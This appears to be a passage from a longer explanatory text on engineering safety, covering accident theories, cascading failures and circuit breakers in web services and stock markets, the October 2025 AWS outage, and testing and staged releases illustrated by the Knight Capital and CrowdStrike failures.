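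Some of Perrow's specific forecasts proved wrong. In the encyclopedia entry, written around 2001, he said that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month. In 2017 nobody died in a crash of a commercial passenger jet anywhere in the world. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) likewise found in *Safer Complex Systems* that good long-term management had steadily reduced accident rates in some industries, though they warn that growing complexity is outpacing the methods that achieved this. Many systems failed in January 2000 because of the year 2000 computer bug, but the failures stayed separate, and Perrow acknowledged that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

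None of this refutes the most useful part of his theory. Complexity and tight coupling plausibly make accidents more likely and harder to stop, and designers can reduce both. Nobody can test his claim that accidents are inevitable, and it adds little to that advice.

### Holes that line up

James Reason, a British psychologist, was more interested in how accidents get past so many defences than in whether they are inevitable. He pictured the defences as a row of barriers with holes in them, an idea known as the Swiss cheese model. Some holes are momentary, such as an operator's slip, while others are dormant for years, such as a poor design, a missing instrument or a staff shortage. An accident happens when holes in every barrier line up.

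One example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open on 6 March 1987. It flooded and capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The company had earlier turned down captains' requests for a warning light.

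The missing light could have been fixed at any time for years. The sleeping crewman is the obvious person to blame, but someone will always oversleep eventually. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, therefore argued that most good remedies for human error are a job for technical managers and regulators rather than psychologists.

The model is easy to remember, but it tempts people to count barriers and forget that one cause can disable several of them. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight from Miami because mechanics had left the rubber seals off all three oil plugs. Dulac and colleagues add that barriers can make people overconfident. Before Challenger's last launch, managers relied on a second seal to hold if the first failed in the cold, but both failed.

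### Nothing broken

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen analysed the same ferry accident and explained it differently. As Dulac and colleagues describe it, separate people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each person's choices made some sense to them, but none of them knew how those choices affected the others'. For example, the ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit this ship, so the crew pumped in water to lower the bow. The timetable then encouraged them to sail before they had pumped it out again, which left the open doors closer to the sea.

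Nancy Leveson built her approach on cases like this. She treats safety as a matter of control, in which people, software, managers or regulators must keep a dangerous process within certain limits. An accident happens when these controllers fail to do so, which is possible even when every component works as specified. Reason's model of barriers and Perrow's model of combined failures can miss such accidents because both start from a component failure or a human error.

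Her standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt probably produced a false touchdown signal. The software stored the signal and cut the engines about 40 metres up, as soon as it was allowed to act on it. Both the legs and the software worked as their designers had specified. Investigators could call this only the most probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

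An analyst applying Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to the lander would start with the loss to avoid, a wrecked spacecraft, and then name the hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her definition of a hazard, which is essentially a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. For the lander, the hazard is having the engines off while it is still above the ground. The analyst would then restate this hazard as a constraint that the engines must stay on until touchdown.

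Next the analyst draws the control loop. The software commands the engines, the leg sensors report back, and the software keeps a record of whether the lander has landed, which Leveson calls its process model. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, in four ways:

- The controller does not give the command when it is needed. If the engines keep firing after touchdown, they could tip the lander over.
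- It gives the command when it should not, and the lander falls.
- It gives the command too early or too late.
- It stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long, for example by ending a braking burn early.

Finally, the analyst looks for ways the controller could come to do this, and especially for ways its process model could be wrong. Anyone who knows that the legs jolt when they unfold can see how the software could record a landing in mid-air. A simple remedy is to have the software discard any touchdown signal from before the final descent. A second sensor on each leg would have offered little protection because it would probably have registered the same jolt.

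Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the system, or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who recommended simpler and looser designs himself. The evidence for Leveson's method is also incomplete, because investigators already knew the causes of the accidents in their paper, and it is much easier to ask the right question about leg sensors after a crash. But the method gives the analyst a definite list of questions to ask beforehand, which neither Perrow nor Reason offers.

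### Guardrails and reports

| View | Guardrails | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Few and simple, with plenty of slack; shut down or shrink what could cause a catastrophe | Helps with ordinary failures but cannot list combinations that have yet to happen |
| High reliability | Backups, and staff with the authority to stop | Reward people who report mistakes, and study near misses |
| Reason | Several different barriers, with a regular search for holes | Finds dormant holes before they line up |
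| Leveson | Constraints that the design enforces | A feedback loop, with somebody responsible for acting on it |

Whether Reason's advice to add barriers conflicts with Perrow's warning about them depends on the barrier. The loose zirconium at Fermi sat in the path of the coolant it was meant to help protect. A lifeboat hardly interferes with the running of a ship, and it works whether the ship has hit a rock or sailed with its doors open. Dulac and colleagues use lifeboats to argue that designers can limit the harm from an accident without predicting every cause. Perrow's objection mostly does not apply to a simple barrier of this kind, kept separate from the system it protects.

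Perrow sharply criticizes how people learn from accidents. If investigators find conditions A and B at a plant that exploded, they blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both and did not explode. The real cause may be some condition C that nobody noticed. Hindsight also affects inspectors. Perrow recounts that American inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas, and afterward called it an accident waiting to happen. Near-miss reports help investigators judge causes because they describe cases in which A and B were present and no accident followed.

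Leveson's view explains why a reporting system can formally exist and still fail. In 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, making about 2,400 people ill and killing seven. The province had closed its own water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over had no duty to tell the responsible ministries when they found bacteria. Dulac and colleagues treat this as the loss of a feedback loop, because testing continued but the officials who could have acted on the results no longer had a way to learn them.

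### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. He mainly objects that AI safety research has concentrated on the model (its training data, objective and error rate) and neglected the people and institutions around it. He and Inioluwa Deborah Raji argue that one should expect models to fail and examine the safeguards that take over when they do.

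Dobbe's longest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, in part because of automated risk scores. Some families lost their homes. He analyses it as a control loop with almost all of its parts missing. Officials had the power to act on a score, but the scores used illegitimate inputs, nobody had modelled how a false accusation affects a household, and no constraint prohibited false accusations. A more accurate algorithm would have accused fewer innocent families, and a working right of appeal would have protected those it still wrongly accused.

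Large language models are harder to analyse this way. Leveson traces most software accidents to flawed requirements, and a general-purpose model has hardly any requirements in her sense, because nobody can list everything it should and should not do. Dobbe calls such models unsafe by design for this reason, and warns that it would be naive to expect her methods to carry over unchanged. Her methods seem easier to apply to what a model can do through its tools. For example, a company that cannot specify every correct answer to a customer's email can still require a person to approve any refund above a certain sum, and then work through the ways an unapproved refund could go out.

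## How internet services and markets stop failures from spreading, 1987 to 2026

A small group of web servers illustrates why Perrow recommended leaving slack in a system. Suppose four servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 340, or 85 each. When one breaks, the other three get about 113 each. If overload makes a server crash, a second one soon fails, and the last two then get 170 each and crash too. With a fifth server, losing one would have left the others with 85 requests each, and the service would have kept running.

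Restarting crashed servers one by one doesn't help, because the first to come back receives all the requests and crashes again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because few servers are still running. If only a tenth of the servers are working, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second.

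### How retries multiply

Programs usually resend failed requests. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The extra 100 fail, and programs resend them a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so 200 fail, then 300. The excess starts at 1 per cent and keeps growing, even though users are making no more requests than before.

Retries add much more load when several layers of a system make them, because the attempts multiply. When someone clicks on a shopping site, code in the browser calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. Suppose each of the three callers makes up to four attempts, and the database is too overloaded to answer. The back end tries the database four times and reports a failure to the front end. The front end then retries three times, and each retry causes four more attempts on the database, for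 a total of 16. The browser also makes four attempts, so one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the overloaded database.

### Keeping an overload small

A timeout limits how long a program waits for an answer. In one of Google's examples, ten front-end servers have 100 threads each, and a thread can work on one request at a time. Together the servers receive 1,000 requests a second, each taking a tenth of a second, so about 100 of the 1,000 threads are busy. Then part of the database becomes unreachable, and 5 per cent of requests get no answer. If the servers wait 100 seconds for each of these, the 50 requests that get stuck each second would need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, five times as many as exist. Too few threads are left for the other requests, and about 80 per cent of all requests fail.

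With a timeout of one second, the stuck requests would occupy only 50 threads, and the other 95 per cent would go through. But if the timeout is too short, slow, legitimate requests fail every time. Servers also need to pass on the time remaining. If a caller allows ten seconds and the first server uses eight, the next should stop after two, because the caller will no longer be waiting for the answer.

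Retries are worth keeping because many faults last only a moment. The usual practice is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and to add a random amount to each wait. Without the random amount, a thousand programs that failed together would all retry at the same time. Google also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process, and warns against retrying at several layers.

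These measures depend on callers behaving properly, but a server can protect itself by shedding load, or quickly refusing some requests so that it can complete the rest. In the four-server example, the three remaining servers could accept 100 requests each and refuse the other 40, so about 12 per cent of requests would fail instead of all of them. A server can also give every caller an answer that takes less computing. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, Google Search looks through a smaller part of its index when it is overloaded.

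Emergency modes like these can be broken for months before anyone notices. Google therefore advises regularly running a few servers close to overload so that the modes get used.

Separating resources also helps contain failures. Engineers call this a bulkhead, after the walls that stop a leak from flooding a whole ship. arc42's *Circuit Breaker*, a short guide for software designers, gives the example of a separate pool of threads for each service a program depends on. Google suggests letting any one client occupy at most 25 per cent of the threads. A similar cap on requests for the unreachable data would have limited them to 250 threads, leaving 750 for the healthy requests, which needed about 95. But reserved threads may sit idle while others are overloaded.

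### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker cuts off calls to a service that keeps failing. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states, including closed and open, named after those of an electrical breaker. The breaker is normally closed, so calls go through while it counts recent failures. If there are too many, say five in ten seconds, it opens. Calls then fail immediately without reaching the service, which gives the service time to recover and keeps the caller from tying up threads while waiting.

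After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open. In the example program in Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*, the next call goes through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait starts again. Sending all the traffic back at once could crash a service that has just recovered.

An open breaker is a safe state only if the caller can manage without the service. A shop can do without product recommendations for a minute, but it can't sell much without taking payments. A breaker can also cut off too much. If one customer in twenty has data on a broken disk, a sensitive breaker may block the other nineteen too. The arc42 guide mentions a gentler alternative, which adjusts the number of simultaneous calls based on response times.

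### Halting a stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. The next year American exchanges introduced circuit breakers that stopped all trading for an hour or more after a large fall. A fall can cause further falls, much as retries can cause more retries, because some traders respond by selling and others by withdrawing their offers to buy. A halt gives buyers time to return.

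The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and trading firms, describes the several changes the exchanges have made to the circuit-breaker thresholds.

| Adopted | Fall that triggers the first halt | Length of first halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then 12% | 1 hour, later 30 minutes | Never used |
| 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | 30 minutes | Stopped trading in October 1997 after a fall of only 4.5% |
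| 1998 | 10% on the Dow | 30 or 60 minutes, none after 2.30 pm | No halt in the crash of May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500, a broader index | 15 minutes, none from 3.25 pm | Four halts in March 2020 |

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent between 2.32 and 2.45 pm and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The fall was too small and too late in the day to trigger a first-level trading halt, which required a drop of 10 per cent.

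A five-second pause in trading seems to have ended the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At about 2.45 p.m. Eastern time, the computers of a Chicago futures exchange automatically stopped trading in a contract that tracks the S&P 500. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and so had an interest in defending the pause, said it let buyers enter orders and started the recovery. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, which advised the two federal market regulators, agreed in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the pause had worked, but doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news were driving the sales.

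The regulators' staff had described the effect of one institution's automated order to sell 75,000 of these contracts. CME Group objected that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading during its execution. Both points can be true, since a moderate order can move prices a long way once buyers have withdrawn.

Exchanges also began pausing trading in individual shares for at least five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Sometimes a single mistaken trade set off the pause, and everyone had to wait even if buyers had already returned. The exchanges later replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades outside the band while allowing others to continue. Trading pauses fully only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

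The four market-wide trading halts of March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, were the first since 1997. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell past the 7 per cent threshold one second after trading opened. The MWCB Working Group found that exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds in good time. The futures exchange, however, relied on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute later, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did become steadier after the halts, but it is not known whether they would have done so anyway.

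### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders, unlike web requests, can react to a circuit breaker before it triggers. If they fear that a halt will stop them from selling, they may sell early, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares mathematical models of a market with and without a halt. In the model with a halt, investors risk getting stuck with shares they would rather sell, so they will hold them only at a lower price, and prices swing more violently near the threshold for a halt. The researchers also studied trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they found that as the market got closer to a halt, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and large falls became more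 likely. This fits the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the halt from that of the fall.

The exchanges' own research, however, suggests that traders did not rush to sell before the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges (2022), the industry's trade group, reported in a press release about its research that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It noted that the index stopped falling when it was down 6.07 per cent on 11 March, and that on the four days with halts it continued to fall afterwards but never reached 13 per cent. These observations are weak support for the group's finding, because price movements after a halt are little evidence of whether people rushed to sell before it, and on 16 March traders had only one second in which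 to do so.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed evidence on whether traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. Market-wide halts are so rare that most studies use individual shares or futures instead, and many early studies used daily prices, which can't show a rush in the last few minutes before a halt.

The case against tight thresholds is stronger. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading when the market fell 5 per cent. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. In the United States, the consensus after October 1997 was that the two triggers had been too low and too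 close together. Traders knew after the first halt that a second would close the market for the day, which may have added to the selling. Chen recommends setting wider thresholds where prices normally move more, and having regulators look for direct signs of a breakdown in trading as well as a fall in prices. He saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown in March 2020.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

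Suppose the broken fourth server comes back while the other three are still running but badly overloaded. The group can now handle 400 requests a second and users are sending only 340, but retries can keep it overloaded. If every request has been failing and each program makes up to four attempts, the servers may be receiving 1,360 requests a second. If they reject the excess with little work, they can complete 400 a second, which is more than the 340 new ones, and the backlog clears. If they work on all of them at once, each answer takes more than three times as long as it should and arrives after the caller has given up, which leads to another attempt, so the servers are fully busy but do almost no useful work.

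In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which drew on outages at Facebook, Bronson and colleagues used the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because something else, such as retries, sustains it. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

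Many operators accept this risk because avoiding it would cost more. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 per cent of them. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives all 3,000 requests a second, ten times what it can handle. Its answers may then come too late for the cache to store them, so the cache stays empty. To be safe without the cache, the operator would have to buy ten times the database capacity or turn away nine users in ten.

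Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 apparent cases. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked. By their count, metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Mistakes by engineers and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers recovered by directly cutting the load, for example by dropping requests.

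Huang and colleagues' survey can't show how common metastable failures are, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages. Some reports were also so vague that the researchers could say only that a metastable failure was plausible. These failures are still difficult to predict. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining queueing theory with simulations to work out when a service is vulnerable, and demonstrate the method on a simple example.

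### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's video and music streaming also failed.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automatic updating of DNS, the directory that programs use to look up a service's numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest list to the directory, so updates can continue if one copy fails. Before starting, each Enactor checks that its list is newer than the last one applied.

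That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old list, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and started deleting outdated lists. The slow Enactor then replaced the new list with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was no longer valid. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list while it was in use, which left DynamoDB's directory entry empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another list, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

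This was a race condition, like the bug that caused the overdoses at Tyler. It could happen only because more than one Enactor was running. The extra copies, meant to protect against a failure, made a new one possible, much as Perrow warned.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 am, after just over two and a half hours. The wider outage continued for almost 12 more hours.

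AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its own physical machines. A management system keeps a lease on each machine by checking in with it every few minutes, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, virtual servers that were already running continued to work, but machines without a lease couldn't take new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the management system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and it queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after engineers had fixed its trigger.

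AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 4.14 am engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. By 5.28 every machine had a lease again.

New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks on load balancers, which share out traffic between servers, therefore failed even when the equipment was healthy. The checking system took this equipment out of service, put it back after the next successful check, and then took it out again. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic switching away from whole groups of data centres and removed still more working capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9.36 am.

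AWS's customer support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system kept running and returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The bypass would have worked for a fail-stop system, which stops responding when it fails.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to test lease recovery, limit incoming work based on queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail. The cap seems especially useful because it doesn't depend on knowing why the checks failed.

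InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage led engineers to debate whether to spread their services over several regions or leave the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia. But a second region helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because a defect made Redshift rely on a login system in Virginia.

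### The published outage review

Internet companies commonly write a review, or postmortem, after a serious outage. In a blameless review, which applies the idea of just culture, the writers explain what people did and knew at the time without looking for a culprit.

Some companies publish these reviews, as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare did after faulty updates. AWS says in its *Post-Event Summaries* that it will publish one after any outage with broad and significant effects on customers, and keep it online for at least five years. Each review must cover the extent of the outage, the contributing factors and the remedies. Huang and colleagues' survey depended on such reports.

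However, AWS writes its own reviews and decides which incidents warrant one, so it may never publish reviews of smaller outages and near misses. The October 2025 review describes the software in detail, but it doesn't explain why the first Enactor was slow or why there was no recovery procedure for the leases, and it doesn't give the number of customers who lost service. After the Armagh disaster, a government inspector could assemble a similar train and test the railway's account on the same hill, but nobody outside AWS had comparable access to its systems.

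Incident reviews are right to leave out blame, but they can also miss management decisions. A review that starts with a software bug may never examine how much spare capacity managers chose to buy or how much time they had engineers spend practising recovery.

A company can publish reviews of its failures and still not apply the lessons widely. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 outage of the same database. Huang and colleagues attribute that outage partly to retries. The 2025 overload was in a different system, so repairs to the database alone would not have prevented it. But by then AWS had published reviews of at least four metastable failures, and its engineers still had to work out how to end this one while it was happening.

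## Testing outside production and releasing in stages, 2010 to 2026

Software companies look for faults in several steps, each closer to real use than the one before. Most faults are easier to find than the race condition behind the October 2025 AWS outage. A tester who ran AWS's address-updating programs at normal speed would probably never have seen it.

Suppose an online shop changes how it calculates delivery charges. Its engineers begin with unit tests, small programs that run one piece of code on its own and check the answer. One might confirm that a 2-kilogram parcel costs £4 to send. Next they install the new code in a staging copy, which runs all the shop's programs outside production with invented customers. There they might find that the new code gives prices in pence but the checkout page treats them as pounds. Then they send the copy simulated traffic, either made-up requests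 or recordings of real ones, at perhaps twice the shop's busiest rate.

Engineers then release the change to real customers in stages. They might first install the new code on one server in a hundred, called a canary after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Monitoring software compares the canary's errors and speed with those of the other servers. If it does no worse for an hour, the change goes to 10 per cent of servers and later to all of them. Otherwise, an automatic rollback restores the old code.

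| Step | What it can catch or limit | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Wrong answers from one piece of code | Mismatches between parts, and inputs nobody thought of |
| Staging copy | Parts that don't work together | Anything that differs in the real system, such as old data or settings |
| Simulated traffic | Slowness, overload, running out of memory | Whatever real users do that the simulation leaves out |
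| Staged release | Faults that appear quickly on real machines | Rare or slow faults, and overloads that occur only when every server has the new code |
| Automatic rollback | Further harm from a fault that the monitoring detects | Harm already done, and faults that trigger no alarm |

If the new code charges everyone £1 too little, the canary runs without errors and appears healthy. Rolling back the code doesn't recover the lost money, and the rollback may fail if the new code has stored orders in a format the old code can't read.

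### Errors in the code that handles errors

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined how much simple testing before release could catch. They studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They randomly selected 198 serious failures reported by users. They classed 48 of these as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

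The developers had designed these systems to survive the loss of a machine, but in 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Only 25 per cent of the other failures involved bad error handling. In one MapReduce failure, the code for handling a rare restart did little more than write a log message, and a programmer had marked it "TODO". When the restart happened, jobs hung, and a user had to log in to some 4,000 machines one by one.

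Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 per cent of all the failures, the mistake was trivial, such as ignoring the error or shutting down the whole cluster over a minor one. In the other 23 per cent, running the faulty lines once in a test would have been enough. A further 34 per cent involved more complex situations that the developers had not anticipated.

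They also found that unit tests could reproduce 77 per cent of all 198 failures, and that three machines were enough to reproduce 98 per cent. The failures were harder to prevent than these figures suggest, because about three-quarters required more than one event, usually in a particular order, and a test is much easier to write once somebody knows which events to combine.

The 58 per cent figure is also imprecise. It represents 28 of 48 failures, so sampling error alone allows a true share of about 44 to 72 per cent, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase. Better evidence comes from a simple program the researchers wrote to search code for the trivial mistakes. They ran it on nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools, and the developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

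### Breaking things on purpose

Error-handling code runs only when something goes wrong, so engineers have to cause faults to test it, which is called fault injection. They might kill a program, delay its messages or simulate a full disk, and then watch what the rest of the system does.

Netflix tests its production systems by deliberately causing failures. Around 2010, while moving its video service to AWS, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when people are available to fix what breaks. Because any server may be shut down, teams have a strong reason to write software that keeps working when one is lost. Netflix later added exercises that move all its traffic out of an AWS region.

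A careful fault-injection experiment starts with a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a video each second. The engineers predict that a fault will not change this measure, inject the fault for a small share of customers, and stop the experiment if the measure drops.

Advocates of this practice, known as chaos engineering, argue that no staging copy matches production closely enough. The real system has millions of impatient customers, years of old data, and forgotten manual changes to its settings. Timeouts and retries also behave differently under real load. Netflix reported only a brief interruption when DynamoDB failed in September 2015, and credited its practice at moving viewers out of a region. Netflix was describing its own success, but the claim is plausible because a plan to move millions of viewers is hard to test any other way.

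One objection to testing on a live system is that its customers have not agreed to take part. For Netflix, the worst likely outcome is that some films stop playing, but the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. Testing on a live system makes sense only if the system has a safe state and the testers can put it in that state quickly.

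Yuan and colleagues questioned how well random fault injection finds bugs. Hadoop's developers already used their own fault-injection tool, so the failures in the study were probably ones it had missed. Random faults seldom hit a system when it is already in the unusual state that a bug requires, and 38 per cent of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Yuan and colleagues suggested starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that runs it. Chaos Monkey is good at showing whether a service survives the loss of one server, but it is much less likely to trigger a rare sequence of events.

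### Three million clean runs

However the tests are done, they can show only that failures are rare, and showing that takes a lot of tests. Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

If each run has a 3/*n* chance of failing, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. So after *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs if none fails, or about 4.7 million if one does.

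Testing cannot realistically show that a system is safe from the rarest disasters. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take a thousand computers running day and night for more than 340 years.

The trials must also resemble real use. Ariane 5's guidance software could have passed three million tests on Ariane 4's trajectory and still failed on Ariane 5's. A staged release provides realistic trials, but perhaps too few to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the canary handles 10,000 requests, there is a 90 per cent chance that the fault will not appear.

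### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, released new software in stages and still lost over $460 million in a morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported these details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

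The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to run on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. From 27 July, Knight copied it to a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The eighth server still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth sent orders without stopping.

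In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. While searching for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle current inputs, and Knight's old code could not handle the flagged orders correctly.

The staged release had little chance of revealing the problem. The exchange's programme had not started, so presumably no flagged orders arrived before 1 August. The five days therefore tested only whether the new code caused harm while idle.

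From about 8.01 that morning until trading opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An automatic control could also have limited the loss before anyone knew the cause, for example by comparing the orders leaving the servers with those coming in. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

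Knight had a smaller accident the previous October. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

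### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company tested each version of the program extensively. It also sent out files of patterns that the program used to detect suspicious behaviour, but it treated these files as data, so it did not release them in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a version of the company's program released in February 2024 introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first patterns sent to customers, the last field contained a wildcard, meaning "match anything", so the program never looked for the missing value. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a pattern without a wildcard in that field. The program tried to read a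 twenty-first value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

Another program had checked the file first, but it also assumed there would be 21 values. All 12 automated test cases used the wildcard. Repeating them a million times without a failure would have put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, but would still not have tested the pattern that caused the crash. The success of earlier patterns in the field did not show that this one was safe, either.

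Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at over 8.5 million. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of them and waited, the damage would have been

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000 machines.

That would have spared more than 8.4 million computers, though 85,000 crashes is still a serious incident. A first stage of one machine in 10,000 would have crashed only about 850 and exposed this fault just as clearly. However, very small stages are less likely to reveal rare faults. By the same arithmetic, if a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a stage needs about 30,000 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it at least once.

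The monitoring would have had to count a lack of response from the first machines as a failure, because a crashed computer cannot send an error report. Automatic rollback would have helped mainly by stopping the file from spreading, since CrowdStrike's driver loads early in Windows startup and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of machines to be back online.

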